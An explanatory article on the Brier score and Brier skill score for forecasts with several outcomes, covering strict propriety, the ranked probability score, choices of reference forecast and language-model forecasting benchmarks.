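# The Brier skill score for forecasts with several possible outcomes

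## What it takes to score a forecast over several outcomes

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, so a lower score means a more accurate forecast. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in 1950 and tried it on forecasts of rain. Forecasting tournaments on politics and sport now use it. A Brier skill score compares a forecast's Brier score with that of a reference forecast, usually a simple one such as the long-run frequency of rain. One recent version uses abstention, meaning no forecast at all, as the reference.

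Two methods that seem more natural than squaring the gaps both fail, and their failures show what a scoring rule (a formula that turns a forecast and the actual outcome into a number) has to do. One method counts how often the forecaster's favourite won. The other awards forecasters the probability they gave the winner.

### Outcomes and forecasts

A forecast needs a definite list of possible outcomes before anyone can score it. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) required the outcomes to be mutually exclusive, meaning no two can happen together, and exhaustive, meaning one of them must happen. "Rain" and "no rain" meet both conditions, but "rain" and "wind" meet neither, because a day can have both or none. When a list meets both conditions, exactly one of its outcomes will occur, so the probabilities must sum to 1.

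The list of possible outcomes can have more than two entries. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the example of forecasting which of four COVID-19 vaccines would prove most effective in clinical trials. The forecast then consists of four probabilities, one per vaccine. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, tells users that their probabilities on a multiple-choice question should sum to 100% and offers a button that adjusts them to do so. The question writer usually makes sure that the list covers every possible outcome, if necessary by adding an entry for "someone else". An open-ended question comes with no list, so the forecaster has to name the possible answers as well as assign them probabilities.

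Elections are a standard case. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) mentions contests between candidates A, B and C among the questions that tournaments set. Suppose one of the three must win, and a forecaster believes their probabilities of winning are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The honest forecast is the list (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). But the forecaster could publish a different list, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and nobody else would know that it differed from what the forecaster believed. The theory of scoring rules depends on this distinction between belief and report.

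A single result is weak evidence of whether the probabilities were good. If B wins, the 0.3 was not a mistake, because events with a probability of 0.3 do happen. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes this problem in the football tournaments of the mathematics department at York, where everyone submits probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In MacKay's imaginary match between Brazil and Ghana, one entrant gives 50%, 30% and 20%, the same numbers as in the election, and another gives 100% to a Brazilian win. Brazil wins, and the second entrant has the best forecast of that match. One match is not enough to tell whether this came from knowledge or luck, so scores are usually averaged over many questions. The scoring rule determines what that average measures.

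### Counting correct top picks

The zero-one score gives a forecaster one point for each question on which the outcome they rated most probable occurred, and no points otherwise. It is easy to compute and explain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), who use this name in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, split the point when several outcomes tie for most probable.

A rule that gives a point whenever the outcome rated most likely happens ignores how likely the forecaster thought each outcome was. Suppose one forecaster gives candidate A a probability of 0.4, B 0.35 and C 0.25, while another gives A 0.99. If A wins, each gets one point. If A loses, each gets nothing, although the first forecaster thought the race was close and the second gave A only a 0.01 chance of losing. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a victory by B would want to know B's probability, which doesn't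 affect the score here.

A high count of correct picks can also reflect an easy question rather than a skilled forecaster. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, has a made-up year of daily rain forecasts in which 304 of 365, or 83%, were right. But 260 of the days were dry, so someone who forecast "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time. The guide warns that the fraction correct can mislead because the most common category dominates it. Even so, the error rate, which is one minus the fraction correct, is the most popular measure in binary classification, according to Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) in *Properization*.

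### Awarding the probability of the winner

The obvious repair is to make the score depend on the size of the probability. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the simplest such rule, in which the score equals the probability given to the correct outcome. If A won, a forecaster who gave A 0.99 would get 0.99, and one who gave A 0.4 would get 0.4. Putting more probability on a wrong outcome tends to lower the score because it leaves less for the correct one. The rule has a flaw, but it is hard to see at first.

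What is wrong appears when the forecaster works out, before the election, which report to submit. With beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an honest report will score 0.5 if A wins, 0.3 if B wins and 0.2 if C wins. Weighting each score by the probability that the forecaster attaches to it gives

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38.

Now let the forecaster claim to be certain of A. The score will be 1 if A wins and 0 otherwise, which on the same beliefs is worth

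0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.50.

So the forecaster expects a higher score from reporting a certainty they do not have. Each 0.1 of probability moved from B to A adds 0.1 × 0.5 to the expected score and subtracts 0.1 × 0.3, a net gain of 0.02. The gain is the same at every step, so the forecaster does best by moving all of B's probability to A. Moving probability from C to A gains even more. Under this rule, the expected score is an average of the forecaster's beliefs weighted by the reported probabilities, so it is highest when all the weight is on the outcome the forecaster thinks most likely.

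This score rewards forecasters for moving their reports towards an extreme, which can be 0 as well as 1. Metaculus asks whether a fair die will show a six. Over the six faces, a forecaster who reports the true 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who reports 5% scores 0.80 and one who reports 30% scores 0.63. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) gives the general result for yes-or-no events: a forecaster whose belief is below one half should report 0, and one whose belief is above one half should report 1. If the belief is exactly one half, all reports do equally well.

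This rule, which statisticians call the linear score, is a standard example of a bad scoring rule. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) uses it that way, and Gneiting and Raftery reject it "despite its intuitive appeal". Brehmer and Gneiting show that, for a yes-or-no event, the linear score turns into the zero-one score, which counts top picks, once forecasters have learned to exploit it. Everyone reports 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to their belief, and gets full marks or none, so the forecasts no longer contain the extra detail that the linear score was meant to reward.

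### Expected score and strict propriety

The sums above are expected scores. To get one, take the score that a report would receive under each outcome, multiply it by the probability that the forecaster believes the outcome to have, and add up the results. If the beliefs are q₁, q₂ and so on, and S(r, i) is the score of report r when outcome i occurs, then

expected score of r = q₁ S(r, 1) + q₂ S(r, 2) + … + qₘ S(r, m),

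where m is the number of outcomes. For the election, the two rules compare as follows.

| Report for A, B, C | Expected score when the score is the winner's probability | Expected score when only the top pick counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the middle column, an exaggerated report has a better expected score than an honest one. In the right-hand column, no report does better than the honest one, but any other report that has A on top does equally well. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true beliefs, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. This has to hold whatever the beliefs are, so the linear score is not proper even though a forecaster who is certain of A does best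 under it by reporting honestly.

Counting top picks is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Bloggers had called this measure, the error rate, improper. Brehmer and Gneiting insist that it is proper, but grant that its lack of strict propriety is a serious limitation. Propriety alone is a weak requirement. A rule that gave every forecaster one point regardless of the report would meet it, because nobody could gain by lying, but it would give nobody a reason to be honest. A strictly proper rule, such as the Brier score, gives a forecaster whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 a reason to report exactly those numbers.

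Brier recognized from the start that weather forecasters might end up "playing the system" by working out which forecast would score well when they should have been studying the weather. Jolliffe and Stephenson use "hedging" for any report that departs from the forecaster's belief, so the term covers exaggeration, unlike in everyday use. The exact definition came a little later. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who designed the programming language Lisp.

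The probabilities in the expected score are the forecaster's own. Jolliffe and Stephenson object to calling them the "true" probabilities of the event, since two forecasters can hold different ones about the same election. Strict propriety guarantees that each forecaster expects the best score from reporting their own probabilities honestly, but it does not show which of them is better informed. The same inequality also holds when the actual long-run frequencies of the outcomes replace the forecaster's beliefs. It then implies that, among forecasters who always repeat the same forecast, the one whose forecast matches those frequencies will have the best average score in the long run. A strictly proper rule can therefore be used both to elicit honest forecasts and to compare them afterwards.

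The argument assumes that forecasters want the best expected score, but a prize based on rank can change what they want, even when the scoring rule is strictly proper. MacKay points out that if only the top entrant in a tournament wins anything, someone in second or third place near the end has reason to declare 100% instead of a sincere 55% and 45%, because they can now win only by taking a risk and getting lucky. The leader has reason to be more cautious. When ahead in the first York tournament with a few games to go, MacKay switched to more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones to protect the lead.

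The best score can be either the highest or the lowest, depending on convention, and Waghmare and Ziegel find both conventions in the literature. The two rules in the table are rewards, so higher is better. The Brier score is a penalty that, on Brier's original scale, used from here on, runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. For skill scores, higher is better. Figures from other works may need converting. MacKay reverses the sign and halves the total, so the worst forecast gets −1, and JWGFVR counts only the "yes" side of a yes-or-no question, which gives a range from 0 to 1.

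### Calibration and resolution

Strict propriety is a property of the rule. The forecasts themselves can be good or bad in two respects that are easy to confuse.

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the outcomes occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many elections, about three in ten of the candidates given a 0.3 chance of winning do win, and the same agreement holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. Resolution is how well forecasts separate cases with different outcome frequencies. It is high if rain is common on days that received one forecast and rare on days that received another.

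Brier's own data show that forecasts can have resolution without being well calibrated. In a set of 85 rain forecasts, it rained in 7% of the cases where the forecaster gave a probability below 0.2, and in 50% of those where the probability was 0.8 or more. The forecasts separated wetter occasions from drier ones, so they had some resolution. But their calibration was poor at the top of the scale, where a forecast of about 90% should have been 50%. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. In an extreme case, a forecaster who announced certain rain before every dry day and certain sunshine before every wet one would have perfect resolution, and anyone who knew to reverse the forecasts could use them.

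The base-rate forecast, which meteorologists call climatology, has the opposite failing. It repeats the long-run frequencies on every occasion. In JWGFVR's made-up year it rained on 105 days out of 365, so the base-rate forecast is a 29% chance of rain every day. Over the year this is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 29% of the days that had a 29% forecast. But it has no resolution, because it gives the wettest day and the driest day the same probability.

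The base-rate forecast is the right one for someone who knows only the frequencies. Yet under the linear score, stating a 29% chance of rain every day earns an average of 0.59 over the year, while stating 0% earns a better average of 0.71. A count of top picks gives both forecasters 71%. A strictly proper rule gives the 29% forecast the better average score. Brier recommended his score partly because a forecaster without skill would do best by stating the base rates rather than always naming the most frequent outcome.

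## The Brier score for mutually exclusive outcomes

To stop forecasters from playing the system, Brier wanted a scheme that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He conceded that this might be impossible in general, but thought he had found such a scheme for forecasts stated as probabilities. The Weather Bureau had been using it for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts, and it met some criticism at first. Brier blamed the criticism partly on misunderstanding and partly on disillusionment, because the scores showed how seldom anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

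### Brier's formula

For one question with m possible outcomes, the formula is

Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₘ − oₘ)².

Here p₁ is the forecaster's probability for the first outcome, o₁ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, and likewise for the other outcomes. For several questions, Brier averaged the scores. His worked example has ten forecasts of rain or no rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the average score was 0.19, compared with 0.42 for a forecaster who put the chance of rain at 0.3 every time.

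The election forecast of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C has three possible scores:

- If A wins: (0.5 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38
- If B wins: (0.5 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.78
- If C wins: (0.5 − 0)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.98

The score reaches its maximum of 2 when a forecast gives a probability of 1 to an outcome that does not happen. The forecast is then off by 1 for that outcome and by 1 for the outcome that does happen, and the squares of these two errors add up to 2. Adding more possible outcomes does not raise the maximum, because the probabilities must still sum to 1.

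Squaring the gaps is essential because adding the plain gaps, ignoring their signs, would reward the same exaggeration as the linear score. If A wins, the gaps of 0.5 at A, 0.3 at B and 0.2 at C add up to 1. This is twice the probability the forecaster did not give A, and it would be the same however B and C shared the other half. The sum of plain gaps is therefore equivalent to the linear score, except that lower values are better.

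### The short form

Expanding the squares gives a version that is easier to compute and to reason about. Let i be the outcome that occurred. Its term is (pᵢ − 1)², which equals 1 − 2pᵢ + pᵢ². Every other term is just the square of a probability. Adding them up and subtracting the total from 1 gives

1 − Brier score = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²).

On this reversed scale higher is better, and the election forecast gets 0.62, 0.22 or 0.02.

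The first term, 2pᵢ, is twice the linear score. It rewards probability on the true outcome, but alone it would push every forecaster towards certainty. The second term, the sum of the squared probabilities, counteracts this. *Scoring Rules*, a text from a forecasting course, describes it as a "quadratic punishment" added to the naive rule.

This deduction grows as the forecast becomes more concentrated. It is ⅓ for an even split over three candidates, 0.38 for the election forecast and 1 for a forecast that is certain of one candidate. Only the first term depends on who wins, so the forecaster can calculate the deduction as soon as the forecast is final.

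Exaggerating a forecast raises the expected value of the first term, but it also raises the sum of squares, which is subtracted. If a forecaster believes the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but moves 0.1 from B to A, the expected value of the first term rises by 2 × 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04. The sum of squares rises by 0.06, from 0.38 to 0.44. The expected score therefore falls by 0.02, whereas the same move raised the expected linear score by 0.02.

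### Proof that the score is strictly proper

Brier stated that honest forecasts get the best expected score, but only for a forecaster who repeats one forecast on every occasion. Beyond that case, he wrote that a little experience with the score would convince people they could not beat it by forecasting only zeros and ones. He gave no general proof, though one takes only a few lines of algebra.

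Let b₁, b₂, …, bₘ be the forecaster's beliefs and p₁, p₂, …, pₘ the report. Both lists sum to 1. The expected value of 1 minus the Brier score is the average of the short form over the possible outcomes, with the beliefs as weights. The first term, 2pᵢ, averages to 2(b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + bₘpₘ). The sum of squares is the same under every outcome, so averaging leaves it alone. This gives

expected value = 2(b₁p₁ + … + bₘpₘ) − (p₁² + … + pₘ²).

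Now take the part of this that belongs to a single outcome, 2bᵢpᵢ − pᵢ². Since (pᵢ − bᵢ)² = pᵢ² − 2bᵢpᵢ + bᵢ², that part equals bᵢ² − (pᵢ − bᵢ)². Adding up over all the outcomes gives

expected value = (b₁² + … + bₘ²) − [(p₁ − b₁)² + … + (pₘ − bₘ)²].

The first bracket contains only beliefs, so the choice of report cannot change it. The second is a sum of squares, which is zero when every reported probability equals the corresponding belief and positive otherwise. Whatever the beliefs are, every dishonest report therefore has a worse expected score than the honest one, so the score is strictly proper.

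The following table applies the Brier score to five reports by a forecaster who believes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Lower is better.

| Report for A, B, C | If A wins | If B wins | If C wins | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
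| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The exaggerated report in the second row scores much better than the honest one if A wins and worse if B or C wins, and the forecaster thinks these two cases are equally likely. Its expected score is 0.06 worse than the honest report's, which equals the sum of the squared differences between report and belief (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01).

Even the honest forecaster expects a score of 0.62, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared beliefs and reflects how open the race is. An honest forecaster who gave the candidates 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would expect about 0.19. A lower score can therefore come from an easier question, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only between forecasters who faced exactly the same situations.

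The incentive to be honest is also weak for small misreports, because the expected penalty grows with the square of the error. Moving 0.1 from B to A adds an expected penalty of 0.02, but moving 0.01 adds only 0.0002. Rounding probabilities to the nearest per cent therefore has almost no effect on a forecaster's expected score.

### The score as a distance

With three outcomes, each forecast is a point in an equilateral triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one outcome, and the center represents equal probabilities for all three. The Brier score is the squared straight-line distance from the forecast to the corner of the outcome that occurred. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) expresses the score in this form. Any two corners are √2 apart, so the largest possible score is 2. With four outcomes the triangle becomes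 a tetrahedron whose corners are also √2 apart, so the maximum is still 2.

Misreporting a belief worsens the expected score by the squared distance between the report and the belief. The same algebra can compare forecasters if the true probabilities replace the beliefs. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that the forecast nearer to the true probabilities has the better expected score.

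The direction of the error doesn't affect the expected penalty. If a forecaster believes the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, reporting 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 worsens the expected score by 0.02, and so does reporting 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The error's position on the probability scale doesn't matter either. A forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is 11% and reports 1% worsens their expected score by as much as one who believes 55% and reports 45%. Many people would think the first error worse, because it makes a real danger look negligible.

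Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by the statistician Leonard Savage on proper scoring rules for yes-or-no questions. If the penalty for believing one probability and reporting another is the same as for the reverse, it must be proportional to the squared difference between the two probabilities. Anyone who wants errors in both directions to count equally therefore has little choice of rule.

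### Two scales for yes-or-no questions

For yes-or-no questions, many works use a simpler formula, which squares the difference between the probability of "yes" and the result, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Waghmare and Ziegel define the Brier score this way for events with two outcomes. Brier's own formula also adds the squared difference for "no". If the probability of "yes" is too low by 0.3, the probability of "no" is too high by 0.3, so the two squared differences are equal and Brier's original score is exactly double the simpler one.

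| Forecast and result | Brier's original | One-probability version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of rain, and it rains | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50% chance of rain, whatever happens | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100% chance of rain, and it stays dry | 2 | 1 |

For yes-or-no questions, both versions of the Brier score are strictly proper and rank forecasts the same way, because one is always double the other. Readers can misinterpret a score quoted without its scale.

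Recent tests of AI forecasters use both versions of the score. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which introduces a set of yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, uses the one-probability version and lists 0.25 as the score for answering 50% to everything. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the original scale, which runs to 2. It reports tests of 12 language models on 230 past questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and 190 of the questions had several options. The best model scored 0.546 and the market's own prices scored 0.498. Both would be far worse than answering 50% every time if they were one-probability scores, but on the original scale an even split over four outcomes scores 0.75.

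A third practice, which *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses, is to divide the sum of squared gaps by the number of outcomes. With two outcomes, this gives the same score as the one-probability version. The election forecast has three outcomes, so its score falls from 0.38 to 0.13. On a question about which of 30 basketball teams will win a championship, complete certainty in the wrong team scores only 2/30, or about 0.07, so bad forecasts can look good when there are many outcomes. Averaging makes more sense for questions where several answers can come true, which the paper also includes, such as which people a president will meet during the year. Each answer is then a separate yes-or-no question, and the probabilities need not sum to 1.

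With several candidates, Brier's formula counts the gaps for the losers as well as the winner, which prevents forecasters from gaining by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the penalty were only (1 − p)², where p is the winner's probability. A forecaster with beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have an expected penalty of 0.400 for reporting them honestly, but only 0.387 for reporting 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. This rule is improper because the forecaster gains by taking probability from the outsider and giving it to the likelier candidates.

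### How the wrong outcomes count

The score counts errors on the outcomes that didn't happen, so two forecasters who gave the winner the same probability can get different scores. Suppose A wins and three forecasters gave A 0.5. The first split the rest evenly between B and C, which scores 0.375. The second gave B 0.3 and C 0.2, which scores 0.38. The third put the remaining half on B, which scores 0.50. In the short form, the reward for A is the same for all three, so their scores differ only because of the sum of squares. Hilfiker and colleagues describe this as a preference for spreading probability evenly over the wrong outcomes. Statisticians disagree about whether a score should have this property.

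Raja, Pinson and colleagues (2022), in *A Market for Trading Forecasts*, call a scoring rule local if it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. The Brier score is non-local because it also depends on the sizes of the other probabilities, though not on which outcomes they belong to. If A wins, a forecast of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, B and C scores 0.38, and so does a forecast of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) describes this property, noting that the score stays the same if the outcomes are rearranged in both the forecast and the result.

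The Brier score gives no credit for a wrong answer that is close to the truth. This is usually harmless for candidates in an election, but it matters more when some wrong answers are closer than others. Raja and colleagues give the example of a farming company that wants a forecast of whether seasonal rainfall will be light, moderate or heavy. If rainfall is light, a forecaster who expected moderate rain was closer than one who expected heavy rain, and the company may care about the difference.

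### The ranked probability score

The usual remedy for ordered outcomes is the ranked probability score, which Epstein introduced in 1969. Instead of comparing probabilities outcome by outcome, it compares running totals. Let P₁ be the probability of the first outcome, P₂ the probability of the first two together, and so on. Let O₁, O₂ and the rest be the same running totals for what happened, so each is 0 until the list reaches the actual outcome and 1 from there on. Then

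ranked probability score = (P₁ − O₁)² + (P₂ − O₂)² + … + (Pₘ₋₁ − Oₘ₋₁)².

The last running total is left out because it is always 1 for both. Lower is better, as with the Brier score.

For rainfall, the score is the sum of two one-probability Brier scores, one for whether the season will be light and one for whether it will be light or moderate. The sum is strictly proper because each Brier score is best in expectation only when its running total matches what the forecaster believes, and the running totals together determine every individual probability.

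Raja and colleagues' example forecast is 0.2 for light, 0.5 for moderate and 0.3 for heavy. Compare it with two invented rivals in a season that turns out light:

| Light, moderate, heavy | Running totals | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 1 | 1.28 | 0.64 + 0 = 0.64 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89 |

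All three forecasts gave the outcome that occurred a probability of 0.2. The second forecast has the worst Brier score because it put the remaining 0.8 on a single wrong outcome. It has the best ranked probability score because that outcome was next to the correct one and the forecast gave heavy rain a probability of zero. The first and third forecasts have the same Brier score, but the first has a better ranked probability score because it gave heavy rain a lower probability.

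With only two outcomes, there is one running total, so the ranked score reduces to the one-probability Brier score. Some works divide the ranked score by the number of running totals so that the worst forecast always gets 1, which would halve the figures in the table. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026), a study of video game forecasts, uses this version.

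The ranked probability score and Brier's original score share a formula and differ only in how they define the distance between outcomes. Each equals the average distance between what happened and an outcome drawn at random from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two outcomes drawn independently from the forecast. For the ranked probability score, distance is the number of steps along the list of outcomes. In the second rainfall forecast, the two average distances are 0.8 and 0.32, so the score is 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64, as in the table. For Brier's original score, the distance between any two different outcomes is 2.

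Hilfiker and colleagues extend the idea to outcomes linked in a network. They treat each link as an electrical resistor and use the resistance between two outcomes as the distance between them. When every outcome is linked to every other, their score is proportional to the Brier score. When the outcomes form a single chain, it equals the ranked probability score. Other cases fall in between, such as labelling photographs, where mistaking a golden retriever for a Labrador is a smaller error than mistaking it for an elephant.

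Using the ranked score means assuming that every step between neighbouring outcomes is equal, but people can sometimes rank outcomes without being able to say how far apart they are. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives bond ratings as an example.

Opinions also differ on when a score should give credit for probability placed on categories close to the actual outcome. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, which is about grading medical images, considers this essential for ordered categories. In football, where a draw falls between a home win and an away win, the ranked probability score is now commonly used, but *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against it.

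The ranked score would be a mistake for outcomes with no natural order, because it can change with the order in which they are listed. Suppose a forecast gives election candidates A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A wins. The ranked score is 0.29 if the candidates are listed as A, B, C and 0.34 if they are listed as A, C, B. The Brier score is 0.38 in either order.

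## Skill scores and the choice of a reference forecast

Easy questions can produce a low Brier score without any skill. In a desert where it rains on one day in ten, stating a 10% chance of rain every day averages 0.18. A skill score allows for this by comparing the forecast with a reference forecast for the same questions:

skill score = 1 − (forecast's Brier score ÷ reference forecast's Brier score).

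Both Brier scores are usually averages over many questions. A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, and one with the same Brier score as the reference has a skill score of 0. A skill score of 0.3 means that the forecaster's error was 30% smaller than the reference's, and a negative skill score means that the forecaster's error was larger.

Gneiting and Raftery give a general version that also works for scoring rules whose best value isn't 0:

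skill score = (forecast's score − reference's score) ÷ (perfect score − reference's score).

Because a perfect Brier score is 0, the skill score simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to the reference's. The highest possible skill score is always 1, but the lowest depends on the reference. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast that gives 100% to the wrong answer has a skill score of −1 if the reference is abstention and −3 if it is a 50% forecast.

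### Four possible references

The ten rain forecasts in Brier's worked example, with their average score of 0.19, show how much the choice matters.

| Reference forecast | Reference's Brier score | Skill of the ten forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Equal probabilities for rain and no rain | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Base rate of 20%, from earlier records | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Base rate of 30%, from the ten occasions themselves | 0.42 | 0.55 |
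| An imaginary crowd of good forecasters | 0.15 | −0.27 |

Base rates are the traditional choice in meteorology. They are a fair standard when the same kind of event recurs and someone has kept records. The two base rates in the table differ because it rained more often on the ten occasions than the recorded rate, a hypothetical figure of Brier's, would suggest. A forecaster who noticed the wet spell and said 30% every time would have a skill score of 0.05 relative to the recorded rate. Brier thought such a forecaster deserved some credit, even though the forecaster could not tell one occasion from another.

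For one-off events, the usual reference is the base-rate forecast, the share of similar questions that ended in "yes". Li, Li and Cong (2026) used it in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* to test language models on Polymarket questions, giving the models only the text of each question. On questions that closed from 30 June 2025 onward, four versions of Anthropic's Claude had one-probability Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. The base-rate forecast scored about 0.216, so the Claude models had skill scores between 0.11 and 0.15. A small model, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234, slightly better than answering 50% every time but worse than the base-rate forecast.

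Equal probabilities require no records, which suits a question like which of four vaccines will work best. However, they depend on which outcomes the question writer lists. Adding eight candidates with no chance of winning to a two-way race raises the Brier score of an even split from 0.5 to 0.9. A forecaster who gives the added candidates zero probability keeps the same Brier score but gets a higher skill score.

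A crowd or a market is usually a much harder reference to beat, because its forecast already reflects what many informed people believe. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) compared four open-weight language models with forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 yes-or-no questions. They first corrected the outside forecasts for miscalibration, using only questions that had already closed. The best language model had a skill of −0.25 against this reference, but combining the models' forecasts with the outside ones gave a skill of 0.03. A forecaster with negative skill against a market can therefore still be useful to someone who has the market's price, if the forecaster's disagreements with the market tend to correct its mistakes.

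On Brier's original scale, that best language model scored 0.19, the same as Brier's rain forecaster. Both therefore have a skill score of 0.81 against abstention, although the rain forecaster did much better than its base rate and the language model did clearly worse than the forecasts already available.

Abstention, the newest of the four references, assigns no probability to any outcome. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) used it as the reference in a test where AI agents forecast world events from a stream of news. Abstention's error is 1 for the outcome that occurs and 0 for every other outcome, so its Brier score is always 1. The skill score is therefore 1 minus the Brier score of the forecast being evaluated.

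### Converting one skill score into another

Anyone who knows how the reference forecast itself scores against abstention can convert between the two scales. Let A be the forecast's score against abstention and R the reference's, both averaged over the same questions. Then

skill against the reference = (A − R) ÷ (1 − R).

For Brier's forecasts, A is 0.81. The 30% base-rate forecast has a Brier score of 0.42, so R is 0.58, and the skill is 0.23 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.55. The formula for going the other way is

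A = R + (1 − R) × skill against the reference.

If the reference forecast gives K outcomes equal probabilities, its Brier score is 1 − 1/K, as Ye and colleagues note, so R, its skill score against abstention, is 1/K. If the reference uses base rates and the outcomes occur at exactly those rates, R is the sum of the squared base rates. This sum is never less than 1/K and rises as one outcome becomes more common. In JWGFVR's hypothetical year, with rain on 29% of days, R is 0.59 for the base-rate forecast.

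Abstention is an easy reference to beat when the question comes with a list of outcomes, because anyone can split the probability evenly over the list. On a yes-or-no question, an even split scores 0.5 without any knowledge of the subject, and a forecaster scores below 0 only by giving the wrong answer a probability of more than 71%. The score from an even split falls as the list grows, to 0.33 with three candidates and 0.03 with 30 basketball teams.

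On the Kalshi questions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, only one of five models from late 2025 had positive skill against the base rate: Claude Opus 4.5, with 0.057. The worst, a version of GPT-5.2, had −0.80. Measured against abstention, the same forecasts from these two models score about 0.55 and 0.13, so even the worst model appears better than abstaining. Open-ended questions have no list of outcomes over which to spread the probability, so abstention is harder to beat. Several of the agents that Goel and colleagues tested on such questions scored below 0.

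### How a skill score can reward hedging

The Brier score is strictly proper, but dividing it by another score can destroy this property. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed this for two ways of calculating skill in *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973). The first divides each forecast's score by the reference's score for the same occasion. The second divides the average score of a collection of forecasts by the reference's average. Both are improper, but the incentive to hedge can be much larger with the first method.

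Suppose the reference forecast gives "yes" 20% and "no" 80%. Its Brier score is 1.28 if the answer is "yes" and 0.08 if the answer is "no". The skill score divides a forecaster's own Brier score by one of these numbers, and a forecaster who thinks the two answers are equally likely doesn't know in advance which one.

| Report for "yes" | Skill if "yes" | Skill if "no" | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|---|
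| 50% (honest) | 0.61 | −5.25 | −2.32 |
| 20% (copying the reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6% | −0.38 | 0.91 | 0.26 |

Dividing by 0.08 instead of 1.28 makes an error count 16 times as much when the answer is "no". The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting as if "no" were 16 times as likely as "yes", giving "yes" a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. The honest report has a very poor expected score because the reference forecast does very well in half the cases.

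A reference forecast that gets the same score under every outcome avoids the problem, because dividing every possible score by the same number and subtracting the result from 1 cannot change which report has the best expected score. Abstention and equal probabilities both meet this condition.

Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that a skill score with a base rate as its reference stays proper if the base rate comes from other data and the denominator is the score that the base rate would achieve in the long run. With a base rate of 20%, the denominator is then always 0.32, instead of 1.28 when the event occurs and 0.08 when it doesn't.

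### Base rates taken from the same questions

People often calculate the base rate from the same questions they are scoring. This is convenient, but it makes the denominator depend on the outcomes, so the skill score is no longer proper.

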